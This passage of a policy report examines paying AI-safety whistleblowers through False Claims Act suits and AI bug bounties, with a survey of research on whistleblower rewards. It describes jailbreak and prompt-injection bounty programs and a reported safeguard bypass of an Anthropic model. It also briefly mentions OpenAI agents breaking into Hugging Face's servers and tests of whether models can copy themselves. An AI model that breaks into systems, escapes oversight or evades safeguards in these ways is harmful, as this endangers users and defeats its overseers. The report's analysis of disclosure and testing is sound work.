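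The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court in Atlanta, reversed Mizelle's ruling on 1 September 2026. It held that a relator does not hold a continuing position, because the role is personal, ends with the case and brings at most one payment. That was enough to decide the appeal, so the court did not say whether relators exercise significant authority (Cleary Gottlieb, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions*, 2026). It sent back to Mizelle the questions of whether qui tam suits violate the Vesting Clause, which places executive power in the president, or the Take Care Clause, which requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

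In *Penelow*, before the Third Circuit, Janssen is using all three clauses to challenge the verdict against it. It also argues that the penalties are unconstitutionally large. The judges heard the case on 18 March 2026 and then appointed a special mediator. The case was still pending in October, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). If the parties settle, the court may never rule on the constitutional question.

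The Fifth Circuit has upheld qui tam suits in the past, but two of its judges, Stuart Kyle Duncan and James Ho, called in 2025 for the court to reconsider, and Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* lists a challenge as pending there. The November ruling against Brook Jackson applied existing law. Willett wrote that the Act deputises private citizens while leaving the claims under the government's control. Defenders of qui tam can use that point, because it is harder to argue that relators have taken over the president's job if his lawyers can end their suits. The argument is weakest when the government has declined to intervene and stayed out of the case, which is also when relators are most useful as a check on the government.

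Lawyers disagree about whether the Supreme Court will take up the issue. Morrison Foerster thinks it probably will. Mintz (2026) thinks the *Zafirov* reversal made review less likely for the Appointments Clause, because five appeals courts have now rejected that challenge and none has accepted it. An AI insider who filed today could easily still be in court when the question is settled. If relators lost on the constitutional question, the government could still sue companies itself, but the insider could not bring her own suit and would have no right to a share of the recovery.

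### Cybersecurity settlements as a precedent

To win, a relator has to show that somebody knowingly made a false claim for government money or caused one to be made. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could naturally have influenced the decision to pay. The Supreme Court said in *Escobar* (2016) that the Act is not for punishing "garden-variety breaches of contract or regulatory violations".

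No AI safety case has yet tested these requirements. The closest precedents are settlements with contractors that the government said lacked the computer security their contracts required. *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (Smoak, 2026) describes the largest of these recent settlements, with a maker of aerospace equipment. National Law Review and Alston Privacy describe others, and the Justice Department has announced settlements with MORSECORP and Honeywell Aerospace.

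| Contractor | Settled | Amount | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Failed security requirements in Army, missile defence and NASA contracts |
| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold agencies gene sequencers with vulnerable software |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with security rules |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Failed security requirements in 29 defence contracts and subcontracts |
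| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Failed security requirements in defence contracts |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2 million | Failed security requirements in a defence contract |

Whistleblowers brought at least five of these six cases. The relator in the Raytheon case, a former director of engineering at the company, received about $1.5 million, or 18 percent of the recovery. That is less than the reported value of Daniel Kokotajlo's equity in OpenAI.

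Illumina's case is the closest to that of a developer selling an unsafe model. The government objected to the product itself and to Illumina's lack of a system for finding and fixing the product's weaknesses. A whistleblower sued in September 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *Recent developments in FCA cybersecurity enforcement for government contractors*, and the company settled less than two years later. The allegations concerned missing safeguards rather than a particular break-in, which suggests that a whistleblower suing over an unsafe AI model would not have to wait for an accident.

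A road-building case is a closer match for skipped tests. Ohio requires companies to test their asphalt mixtures before they begin work on federally funded roads. Two companies allegedly copied data from earlier submissions for more than a decade instead of testing, and in 2026 they agreed to pay a combined $30 million. Relators had brought claims in that case too, according to the Justice Department's *Asphalt companies agree to pay $30 million*.

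These cases help indicate what the government will pursue, but they don't bind courts because the companies settled. Starks (2026) reported in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* that ILC's parent company said it settled without admitting liability. The government accused the companies of breaching specific duties, and a contract that asked only for "responsible" AI would give a relator a much weaker basis for a claim.

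### A developer that certifies tests it did not run

Suppose the engineer's company sells its model to a federal health agency for $20 million and bills the agency in 24 monthly invoices. The contract requires the biological-weapons tests that her managers skipped, and prices them at $2 million. In each invoice, the company certifies that it has completed the tests, but her logs show that it has not.

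A relator needs a false statement about the past, and the certificates are such statements. If the company had only promised to follow its safety framework, she might have no case. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held that Detroit's promise to comply with federal transport rules could not support a fraud claim because it concerned future conduct.

The engineer's warnings to her managers would help prove knowledge. Since the Supreme Court's *SuperValu* decision in 2023, knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed, so a company cannot escape liability by thinking up a reasonable excuse afterwards. Managers who honestly thought that tests of an older model satisfied the contract might have a defence, but it would be weaker if the engineer had told them in writing that the old tests did not count.

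Materiality would probably be the hardest part to prove. The $2 million price for testing suggests that the agency cared about it, and a record of the agency rejecting untested models would be stronger evidence. But if officials learned about the missing tests and kept paying because they needed the model, the company would argue that the certificates had made no difference to the agency's decision to pay.

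The size of her award depends mainly on how the court measures the agency's loss. The loss may be only the cost of the testing the agency paid for, or it could be the whole price if the agency received a model that it could not safely use and would never have bought. In either case, the 24 invoices add between $343,000 and $687,000 in penalties.

| Government's loss | Triple damages plus penalties | Her share if the department joins | Her share if it declines |
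|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $6.3–6.7 million | $1.0–1.7 million | $1.6–2.0 million |
| $20 million | $60.3–60.7 million | $9.1–15.2 million | $15.1–18.2 million |

These amounts are for a complete victory, and a settlement would usually bring less. If reporting were certain to cost her $2 million in equity, her share of the recovery from the smaller loss would rarely make up for it, even if she were sure to win. If the loss were the larger one and the department joined her suit, she would break even with a 13 to 22 percent chance of winning.

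### A hospital that bills for a faulty system

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read scans and charges Medicare $100 for each reading. In January, its doctors check the results and find that the system misses many tumours. Managers keep using it and bill Medicare for another 10,000 readings by the end of the year.

The hospital made no knowingly false claim before January if it had no reason to doubt the system. For the later bills, a relator would have to show more than poor quality. Medicare pays for many mistaken readings by human doctors, and a mistake does not make a bill fraudulent. She would have to argue that the readings were so unreliable that they were worthless, or that the hospital had certified something specific and untrue about them.

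If she succeeded, triple damages on the government's $1 million loss would be $3 million, and the penalties on 10,000 claims would be at least $143 million. A court might find those penalties excessive, as Janssen says its own are, and the department has traditionally not asked for penalties when it settles. A settlement based on triple damages alone would give her between $450,000 and $750,000 if the department joined the suit.

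The company that made the system could also be liable, because the Act covers those who cause others to submit false claims. An employee of that company might sue if it had hidden bad test results from the hospital to keep the hospital billing.

The case would be much easier if the AI system invented illnesses, because one that misses real tumours could kill people and still produce bills that are hard to call false. Medicare Advantage pays private insurers more for sicker patients. In January 2026, affiliates of the health company Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million over allegations that they had added invalid diagnoses to patients' records. In March, another insurer, Aetna, agreed to pay $117.7 million, partly over allegations that it had left diagnoses in place after its own reviews showed that the records did not support them. An AI system that invented illnesses would fit this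 pattern closely, though it might harm no patient.

### Dangers that cost the government nothing

The Act does not cover a danger that involves no government money. It would not apply, for example, if a developer trained a model with investors' funds, skipped its tests, and then used the model only inside the company or sold it to the public with no federal customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the break-in itself was not a claim for payment.

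A relator might try to get round this by arguing that the company had cheated the government out of a fine. The Act does cover people who knowingly avoid paying what they owe, but the debt must already exist. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected a suit alleging that an IT company had applied for cheaper visas than it should have, because the company had no established duty to pay for visas it never requested. A claim based on a fine that no authority has imposed would probably fail for the same reason.

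The false statement in a False Claims Act suit has to bear on what the government is paying for, so a federal contract does not expose the rest of a developer's business. A certificate about the model an agency bought would not help an employee who knew about a more dangerous model the agency had not bought. Agencies could extend the law's reach by requiring specific tests of every model a contractor trains and a dated certificate with each invoice, but they would need enough bargaining power to make a frontier developer sign.

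## Bug bounties: from software flaws to model behaviour

A bug bounty can pay someone for reporting a flaw that broke no law and cost the government nothing. Many safety reports to the SEC or under the False Claims Act would fail for lack of a legal violation or a loss to the government. However, the company controls every step of a bug bounty.

### From published rules to payment

A company starts a bug bounty by publishing its scope, which lists the products outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. Google has run a bounty since November 2010, and its scope includes almost every service on google.com and youtube.com that handles sensitive user data. Many companies hire a platform to receive the reports. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd, and Anthropic uses HackerOne.

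Probing someone else's computers without permission can be a crime, so bug bounty rules normally include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules. Anthropic offers one in the May 2026 rules for its public security bounty. Testers must not harm customers, keep data they come across, or exploit a flaw further than needed to prove it. Anthropic alone decides whether a tester has acted in good faith, and its promise does not bind prosecutors.

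A tester who finds a flaw sends the company a description and the steps that reproduce it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, and it pays nothing if a report lacks the detail its staff need to reproduce the problem. When two people report the same flaw, only the first earns a bounty. Staff also rate the flaw's severity, and a higher rating usually brings a higher payment. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a shared scale for software flaws.

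Anthropic says it supports testers' right to publish a flaw after engineers have repaired it, but asks them to tell nobody until the company confirms in writing that they may. Its rules set no deadline for the company to reply.

Anthropic is stricter with other companies. When its models find flaws in their software, it sets a deadline after which it will disclose the details. For serious flaws that it reports from January 2027, the deadline will fall from 90 days to 30, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) links the change to AI, which makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Testers who follow Anthropic's own rules give up the pressure that a deadline puts on a company to act.

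### Participation and cost in software security

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated in 2023 that ordinary bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 of prize money. Earnings are very uneven. By 2022 the top 22 testers on HackerOne had each earned more than $1 million. Testers can also work for weeks and earn nothing if their reports turn out to be duplicates.

SecurityWeek reported that Google paid $12 million in bug bounties in 2024 and $17 million in 2025. Those sums exclude the wages of the staff who sort the reports, including a growing number of worthless AI-generated ones, and of the engineers who fix the flaws. But a company pays bounties only for flaws it has confirmed, while it pays salaried testers whether or not they find any.

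AI companies also run ordinary security bounties. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards for all but the least serious security flaws. An exceptional finding can now earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

### OpenAI's safety bounties

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not count as security flaws. It covers three areas:

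- **Agents that cause harm.** OpenAI pays for attacks in which text planted by a stranger takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material.
- **Leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information**, including information about how its models reason.
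- **Evasion of account controls**, such as getting round a suspension or a block on automated use.

The last two protect OpenAI's business at least as much as they protect the public.

The program excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI's example is a jailbreak that only makes the model rude or produces facts anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside the three areas if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy.

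OpenAI's safety bounty pays at most $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear steps for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI has discretion over whether to pay and how much. Its top base reward for a security flaw is more than 13 times the safety maximum, and the November increase applied to the security program.

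OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks in private competitions. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, here a single prompt that would get the model to answer all of the program's five test questions about biological dangers. Entrants had to apply by 22 June 2026 or receive an invitation, and a non-disclosure agreement covered everything they typed, found or discussed.

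OpenAI had offered the same top prize in earlier rounds, including its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which also offered $10,000 to the first team to get answers to all ten questions using several different prompts. In the 2026 round, it said only that it might pay smaller amounts for partial success. Someone who found a second universal jailbreak a day after the winner could not have claimed the main prize, even though OpenAI would have needed to know about both.

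### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code but not its models' outputs. Anyone can report a jailbreak by email, but the company doesn't promise payment. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks through separate programs that test its classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. In 2025 Anthropic listed a bounty among the measures it used to meet its own safety standard for more capable models.

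Anthropic's top reward was $15,000 in 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). It had risen to $25,000 in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. That program gave selected testers access to an unreleased version of the classifiers. The top reward is now $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Participants need relevant experience and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

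These contests have bought a lot of testing for little money. Anthropic estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to beat a prototype in an early contest. A challenge in February 2025 drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000, or about 18 cents per interaction. Only one team passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

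Google started a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It had already paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws under its older programs. The new program pays up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The highest rewards go to attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and the same attack on a less important product earns less. Like OpenAI, Google does not pay people for getting a model to produce forbidden content.

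| Program | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Harmful agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI, biological | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | $25,000 | Vetted testers under a non-disclosure agreement; applications closed in June 2026 |
| Anthropic, classifiers | New jailbreaks that work across many dangerous questions | $35,000 | Vetted testers under a non-disclosure agreement |
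| Google, AI products | Hijacked accounts, stolen data and similar attacks | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | The public |

### Six paid reports

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* also criticises how little OpenAI pays out. It found that OpenAI had rewarded only six reports in its safety program, with an average payment of $250 over the previous three months. That is also the minimum, so every tester paid in that period must have received $250. The paper dates the program to July 2025, but six rewards would be less meagre if the count began with the public launch in March 2026.

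The author thinks the most likely explanation for the six payments is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Other possible explanations are that few people know about the program, that most entrants send weak reports, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or rejects, or why. It could publish the number of submissions and the reasons for rejections without revealing how any attack works. It could also let an independent reviewer read a sample of the most sensitive reports.

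In December 2026 a researcher said Anthropic had not answered his emails about flaws in its models, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026). In July, he and collaborators at CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, had described several ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots, at least one of which reportedly still worked. His account alone does not show how Anthropic treats most reports. But the three-day promise in the company's security rules does not clearly extend to reports about model behaviour, so Anthropic may have had no deadline for answering him.

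### Flaws that come and go

Most software flaws give the same result each time a tester repeats the same steps, but a language model can refuse a request four times and comply on the fifth. OpenAI's 50 percent reproducibility threshold saves its staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some serious attacks. An attack on AI agents that works one time in ten would fall far below the threshold, yet an attacker who put it where 1,000 agents would read it could expect to hijack about 100 of them.

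The rule is also hard to apply near the threshold. If an attack works 60 percent of the time and OpenAI tries it ten times, there is about a one in six chance that it will succeed fewer than five times and the tester will lose the bounty through bad luck. OpenAI's detailed rules do allow for less reliable attacks with a serious effect if the tester can show that the result was not a one-off. The Forum essay argues for a much lower threshold, because a terrorist group might need a jailbreak to work only once.

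### Repairs with side effects

A software engineer can often remove a flaw by changing a few lines of code, but no particular line makes a language model answer a dangerous question. The developer has to retrain the model or add a filter, and either can affect harmless requests. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a related distinction between security flaws, which need a fix, and abuse risks, which are often part of a useful feature the company wants to keep.

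An episode in June 2026 shows how disruptive a repair can be. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a newly released Anthropic model, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model on 12 June, three days after their release. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

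By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocked legitimate coding requests more often. Anthropic said that probably no model could be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. A developer that promises to pay for every jailbreak may therefore have to keep paying indefinitely.

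### No agreed measure of severity

The government and Anthropic also disagreed sharply about how serious the Amazon finding was. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so in its view the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but officials had no accepted scale of severity they could use to dispute it. A fair price for a jailbreak is hard to set when a government and a developer can disagree about whether it is an emergency or a routine bug.

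Anthropic has since published a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic illustrates the draft with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

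Anthropic designed the scale to decide how urgently to respond, and using it to set bounties would create odd incentives. A tester's payment could shrink if a rival released a stronger model while she waited for an answer. She could also earn less for reporting a technique she had kept secret than for reporting one already circulating online, because attackers are less likely to discover the secret one. Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks of this kind through HackerOne, but it has not mentioned payment in its announcements of that channel.

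### Dangerous findings and secrecy

Publishing an ordinary software flaw is usually safe once most users have installed the fix, but a method of extracting instructions for a biological weapon from a model may stay dangerous for years, because it might work on other models and the instructions would remain usable. This is a good reason for the non-disclosure agreements in the biological bounties. But companies can also use these agreements to hide results that are merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot check which kind of result a company is withholding.

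Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that bounties could reduce public knowledge, because people were already posting AI failures online for free and a bounty would give them a reason to send the evidence privately to the company instead. It pointed to a contest in which OpenAI asked for feedback on ChatGPT, received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits, but had not released the entries. Rethink Priorities recommended that judges publish submissions by default and explain publicly whenever they think one is too dangerous to release.

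The testing can be dangerous too. Professional evaluators use a sealed environment to test whether a model can copy itself to other computers, but a member of the public seeking a bounty might run the test on the open internet. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, told Rethink Priorities that well-resourced people with bad intentions would probably find such capabilities anyway, so bounties mainly help well-meaning people find them first. Rice has a commercial interest in this view because HackerOne sells bounty programs. His argument is also weaker for flaws that developers can't fix quickly, which include many model flaws.

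### Bounties run by third parties

In the design that Rethink Priorities liked best, an independent organisation or a government, rather than the developer, would set the scope by defining the dangerous capabilities in advance. Members of the public would then try to show that a released model has them.

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model and reports that it cannot plan and carry out a convincing phishing campaign to trick people into giving up their passwords. A bounty organiser publishes that finding as a threshold and offers a prize to anyone who can prove it wrong in a controlled test. If a tester succeeds, the organiser checks the evidence without letting the developer decide whether the result counts, then warns the developer and publishes as much as it safely can.

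Precise thresholds would make large prizes affordable, because few people could meet them. Rethink Priorities suggested up to $1 million per prize, compared with up to $10,000 in open contests where a developer's own panel picks the winners. It expected a well-resourced trial to cost up to $500,000 and take four months of staff time. The money would probably have to come from governments or philanthropists, since most of the benefit goes to the public and little to the organiser.

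The organiser would still depend on the developer, which can close the accounts testers use to reach the model. Rethink Priorities recommended that organisers get legal advice before running a contest on someone else's system. It preferred to have the developer's consent, but the developer can bargain over the thresholds before agreeing.

In the first half of 2023, Rethink Priorities recommended only trial bounties, with a yearly review of whether they had become too dangerous. It doubted that bounties would remain worthwhile as models grew more capable. Models have since become far more capable, which makes it more important to discover mistakes about thresholds but also makes careless testing more harmful.

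### Safe harbours and shared reporting

Testers also need protection when no bounty covers their work. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) found that few had kept the promise. Companies' terms of service still prohibited much safety research, so a researcher who showed that a model was dangerous risked a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

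Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to add a safe harbour for AI researchers to a pending bill on access to social media data. Congress had also created a Defense Department bounty for security flaws in AI models, and they proposed extending it to unsafe behaviour. Several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them. The bounties that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now run address part of the complaint, but a company's safe harbour usually protects only research that follows its own rules, so a researcher who studies jailbreaks those rules exclude may have no protection.

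A law could let a court, rather than the company, decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. It would have to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Critics worry that more testing would increase the danger. Klyman and colleagues reply that foreign adversaries will look for the flaws anyway, and that a safe harbour would protect only people who follow strict rules. They do not explain how those rules should treat a finding that the developer cannot repair.

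The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but testers have no common place to report it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to send a separate report to each company. This creates more work for testers, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent them from reporting the flaw to other companies. In OpenAI's biological bounty, the agreement covered all findings, so a tester might have been unable to warn a rival whose model had the same weakness.

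Klyman and colleagues proposed a shared channel for reporting AI flaws, which they compared to a helpline. Anthropic has taken some steps toward this by working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale and promising to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks. But the companies still receive the reports first and decide which are significant.

### Products, not conduct

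In all these programs, outsiders test something that a company gives them access to. Suppose one of them tries the model that the engineer's managers did not test for biological-weapons risks, and finds that it answers every forbidden question. The company might pay him $25,000 and improve its classifiers. He would have shown that the model was dangerous, but he could not know that the company had skipped the tests before launch or told investors it had run them.

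The engineer does know about the skipped test, but her logs would earn her nothing because none of these bounties pays for such evidence. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring would also have earned nothing. Their warning was about how the company supervised models in its own test environment, which no outside tester could have inspected. A company can open an unreleased system to selected testers, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, but it chooses which system they see.

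A developer could in theory offer a bounty for proof that it had broken its own safety framework, and open it to employees. But it would be paying for evidence against itself and judging whether that evidence was good enough. It could also narrow the rules after an embarrassing report, since companies generally reserve the right to change them. A third party could set the thresholds and guarantee the prize, but its testers would still be examining the model, and the proof of what managers knew would remain on the company's servers.

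## Does paying bring out more and better information?

A reward is worth paying only if it produces reports that investigators can use and would not have received anyway. Researchers have tested both conditions, though almost always for fraud, where court files and company accounts supply the data. They have also studied whether companies behave better once their own staff can earn money by exposing them.

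### Who comes forward when there is money in it

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They took the cases from shareholder lawsuits, dropped the weak ones, and read about 800 news articles on each of the rest. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, auditors 10 percent, and the SEC 7 percent.

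Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where an employee who finds fraud can often bring a qui tam suit, but only 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after adjusting for other differences between industries. Successful relators in the sample received $46.7 million on average, which reflects the size of these frauds.

The comparison can't prove that money made the difference, because a billing clerk may recognise a false Medicare claim more easily than a bank teller recognises a false balance sheet. But Dyck and colleagues also found no sign that employees exposed more frauds after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave staff of listed companies new protection from retaliation. This is weak evidence, since they had only a couple of years of data after the change, but it fits the view that protection alone does not bring many people forward.

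Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, came closer to isolating the effect of money. Each federal appeals court sets rules for the trial courts in its region, and three of them made qui tam suits more lucrative in theirs. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ended the Justice Department's veto over settlements in suits it had not joined, so relators could offer companies a broader release from liability in exchange for a larger settlement. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit let relators recover more than the damages they had first alleged, and in 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far greater than the damages. Using 5,138 suits filed between 1994 and 2012, the researchers compared the change in filings in these regions with the change in the rest of the country.

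Trial courts in the three regions received 6.9 percent more suits after the decisions. The average court had fewer than three suits a year, so the increase was roughly one extra suit per court every four or five years. The Justice Department also investigated suits in those courts for 36.5 percent longer. Dey and colleagues take this as a sign of better information, since the department has little reason to spend time on a hopeless complaint. The share of suits that the department joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent.

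The evidence that filings rose is stronger than the evidence that their quality improved. Relators can often choose where to sue, so the extra suits might have come from other regions, but the researchers found no matching fall in filings there. A long investigation, however, may mean that a complaint was confusing rather than valuable. The 1994 decision also gave the department a reason to join more suits in the western states, because joining was now the only way to stop a relator and a company from settling at the government's expense. It might therefore have joined more suits even if relators' evidence had not improved.

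National figures suggest the opposite about quality. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, counted the health care suits that relators had filed since 1987. The number that ended in a settlement levelled off at about 75 a year in 1995, while filings kept rising, so most of the later growth was in suits that recovered nothing. The total recovered still grew from about $81 million in 1995 to more than $4 billion in 2012, although one settlement made up $1.5 billion of the 2012 total. These figures are compatible with the findings of Dey and colleagues, who compared regions over the same years and so removed most national trends. But the national figures show that a regulator can't assume that doubling the number of reports will double the number of successful cases.

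None of these researchers could compare otherwise identical cases with and without a reward, but experiments can. Dey and colleagues cite Pope and Lee (2012), which used a sample of MBA students, as evidence that a bounty makes people more willing to report questionable acts. They cite a similar finding for internal auditors whose own employer offered the incentive. Wallmeier's 2023 review of the experiments also concluded that rewards make people more likely to report, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). The weakness is that students who say they would report an imaginary employer risk nothing by saying so.

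### What an insider adds to an investigation

More reports are useful only if they help to prove something. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared federal cases about false financial statements with and without an employee whistleblower. According to the finance magazine CFO, it covered 658 investigations, 22.5 percent of which involved a whistleblower.

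Investigations with a whistleblower were 8.5 percent more likely to end in a financial penalty for the company and 6.6 percent more likely to bring criminal sanctions against employees. When the government penalized a company, Call and colleagues' model predicted an average penalty of $8.7 million without a whistleblower and more than $30 million with one. The predicted prison sentence for a guilty employee rose from 22.5 months to 41.9 months with a whistleblower. Call and colleagues advise caution about these amounts because a few very large cases distort the averages.

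Whistleblowers may also be drawn to the worst frauds, which would bring heavy penalties anyway. The researchers tried to control for this using the factors officials say they consider when setting penalties, such as how many people took part and how far the company cooperated. But they could not control for everything an investigator sees in a file, or tell whether investigators had used what the whistleblowers knew. They identified most of the whistleblowers from retaliation complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, a labour agency that must pass such complaints to the SEC.

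ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reported that in 135 of the 148 cases with a whistleblower, the whistleblower came forward after the investigation had begun. The whistleblower could have prompted the investigation in only the other 13. Investigators discovered the misconduct sooner when a whistleblower had tipped them off, but proceedings tended to last longer when one joined a case already under way.

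Interviews with relators suggest that these latecomers can help investigators gather and interpret evidence. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 people whose suits against drug companies had succeeded. Fifteen had taken an active part in the investigation by recording meetings and phone calls or copying files that investigators asked for. Relators also explained companies' internal documents after the Justice Department had obtained them. One estimated that the work took thousands of hours over five years.

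An AI regulator would need this kind of help at least as much, because a log of test results may mean little to anyone who did not design the test. But Call and colleagues did not set out to test a reward program, and the complaints they used date from 2002 to 2010, before the SEC's program began. Their results show that insiders' information is probably worth paying for, but they do not show that payment is needed to get it.

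### Do companies cheat less?

The largest benefit of a reward scheme may be the fraud it deters, which is also the hardest to measure. Two teams looked for signs of deterrence in the accounts of listed companies before and after the SEC's program took effect in 2011.

Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, found that fraudulent financial reporting became significantly less likely. An earlier summary of their work, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), explains the method. Company accounts include accruals, such as revenue that a customer has not yet paid, which managers can inflate to make results look better. Wiedman and Zhu estimated each company's expected accruals from its cash flow, sales and assets, and treated the difference between actual and expected accruals as a sign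 of aggressive accounting. That difference shrank by about 11 percent after the program began.

Many other things changed between 2006 and 2014, the years the researchers studied, including a financial crisis and the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act, so they looked at companies that the program should have affected less. Canadian companies improved less than American ones. Health care companies, whose employees could already bring qui tam suits, did not improve significantly. Among 224 companies with ratings for their internal reporting systems, those with the worst systems improved most. Each comparison has flaws, but another explanation would have to account for all three results.

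Berger and Lee used differences between state laws to estimate the SEC program's effect on fraud. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own versions of the False Claims Act that covered financial fraud. If a state's pension fund owned shares in a company that falsified its accounts, a whistleblower could argue that the company had defrauded the state. Companies in those funds therefore already faced the risk of paid whistleblowers before 2011, while the SEC program newly exposed the others to it. Berger and Lee estimated each company's probability of fraud from warning signs in its accounts. That probability fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies relative to the rest.

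They also found that the state laws offering whistleblowers more money deterred more fraud. This is the best evidence that the payments themselves matter, because the SEC program and the state laws usually combine payment with protection from retaliation.

Both teams measured warning signs rather than proven frauds, so some companies may only have learned to make their accounts look normal. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Lee had earlier estimated a fall of about 7 percent, according to Chicago Booth. Berger and Lee did not assess what the program costs companies or the government.

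Leder-Luis measured deterrence in dollars. He grouped suits over Medicare fraud by type of fraud and studied the four groups with settlements above $100 million that he could trace in Medicare's payment records. For each group, he estimated what Medicare would have spent without the suits, based on other kinds of spending, or other hospitals, that had followed a similar path. He then added up the difference between estimated and actual spending over five years.

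| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated savings over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating costs to claim extra payments for expensive patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| Admitting patients who did not need a hospital bed | $172 million | $1.2 billion |
| Keeping patients in hospital after minor spinal surgery | $214 million | $281 million |
| Promoting Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |

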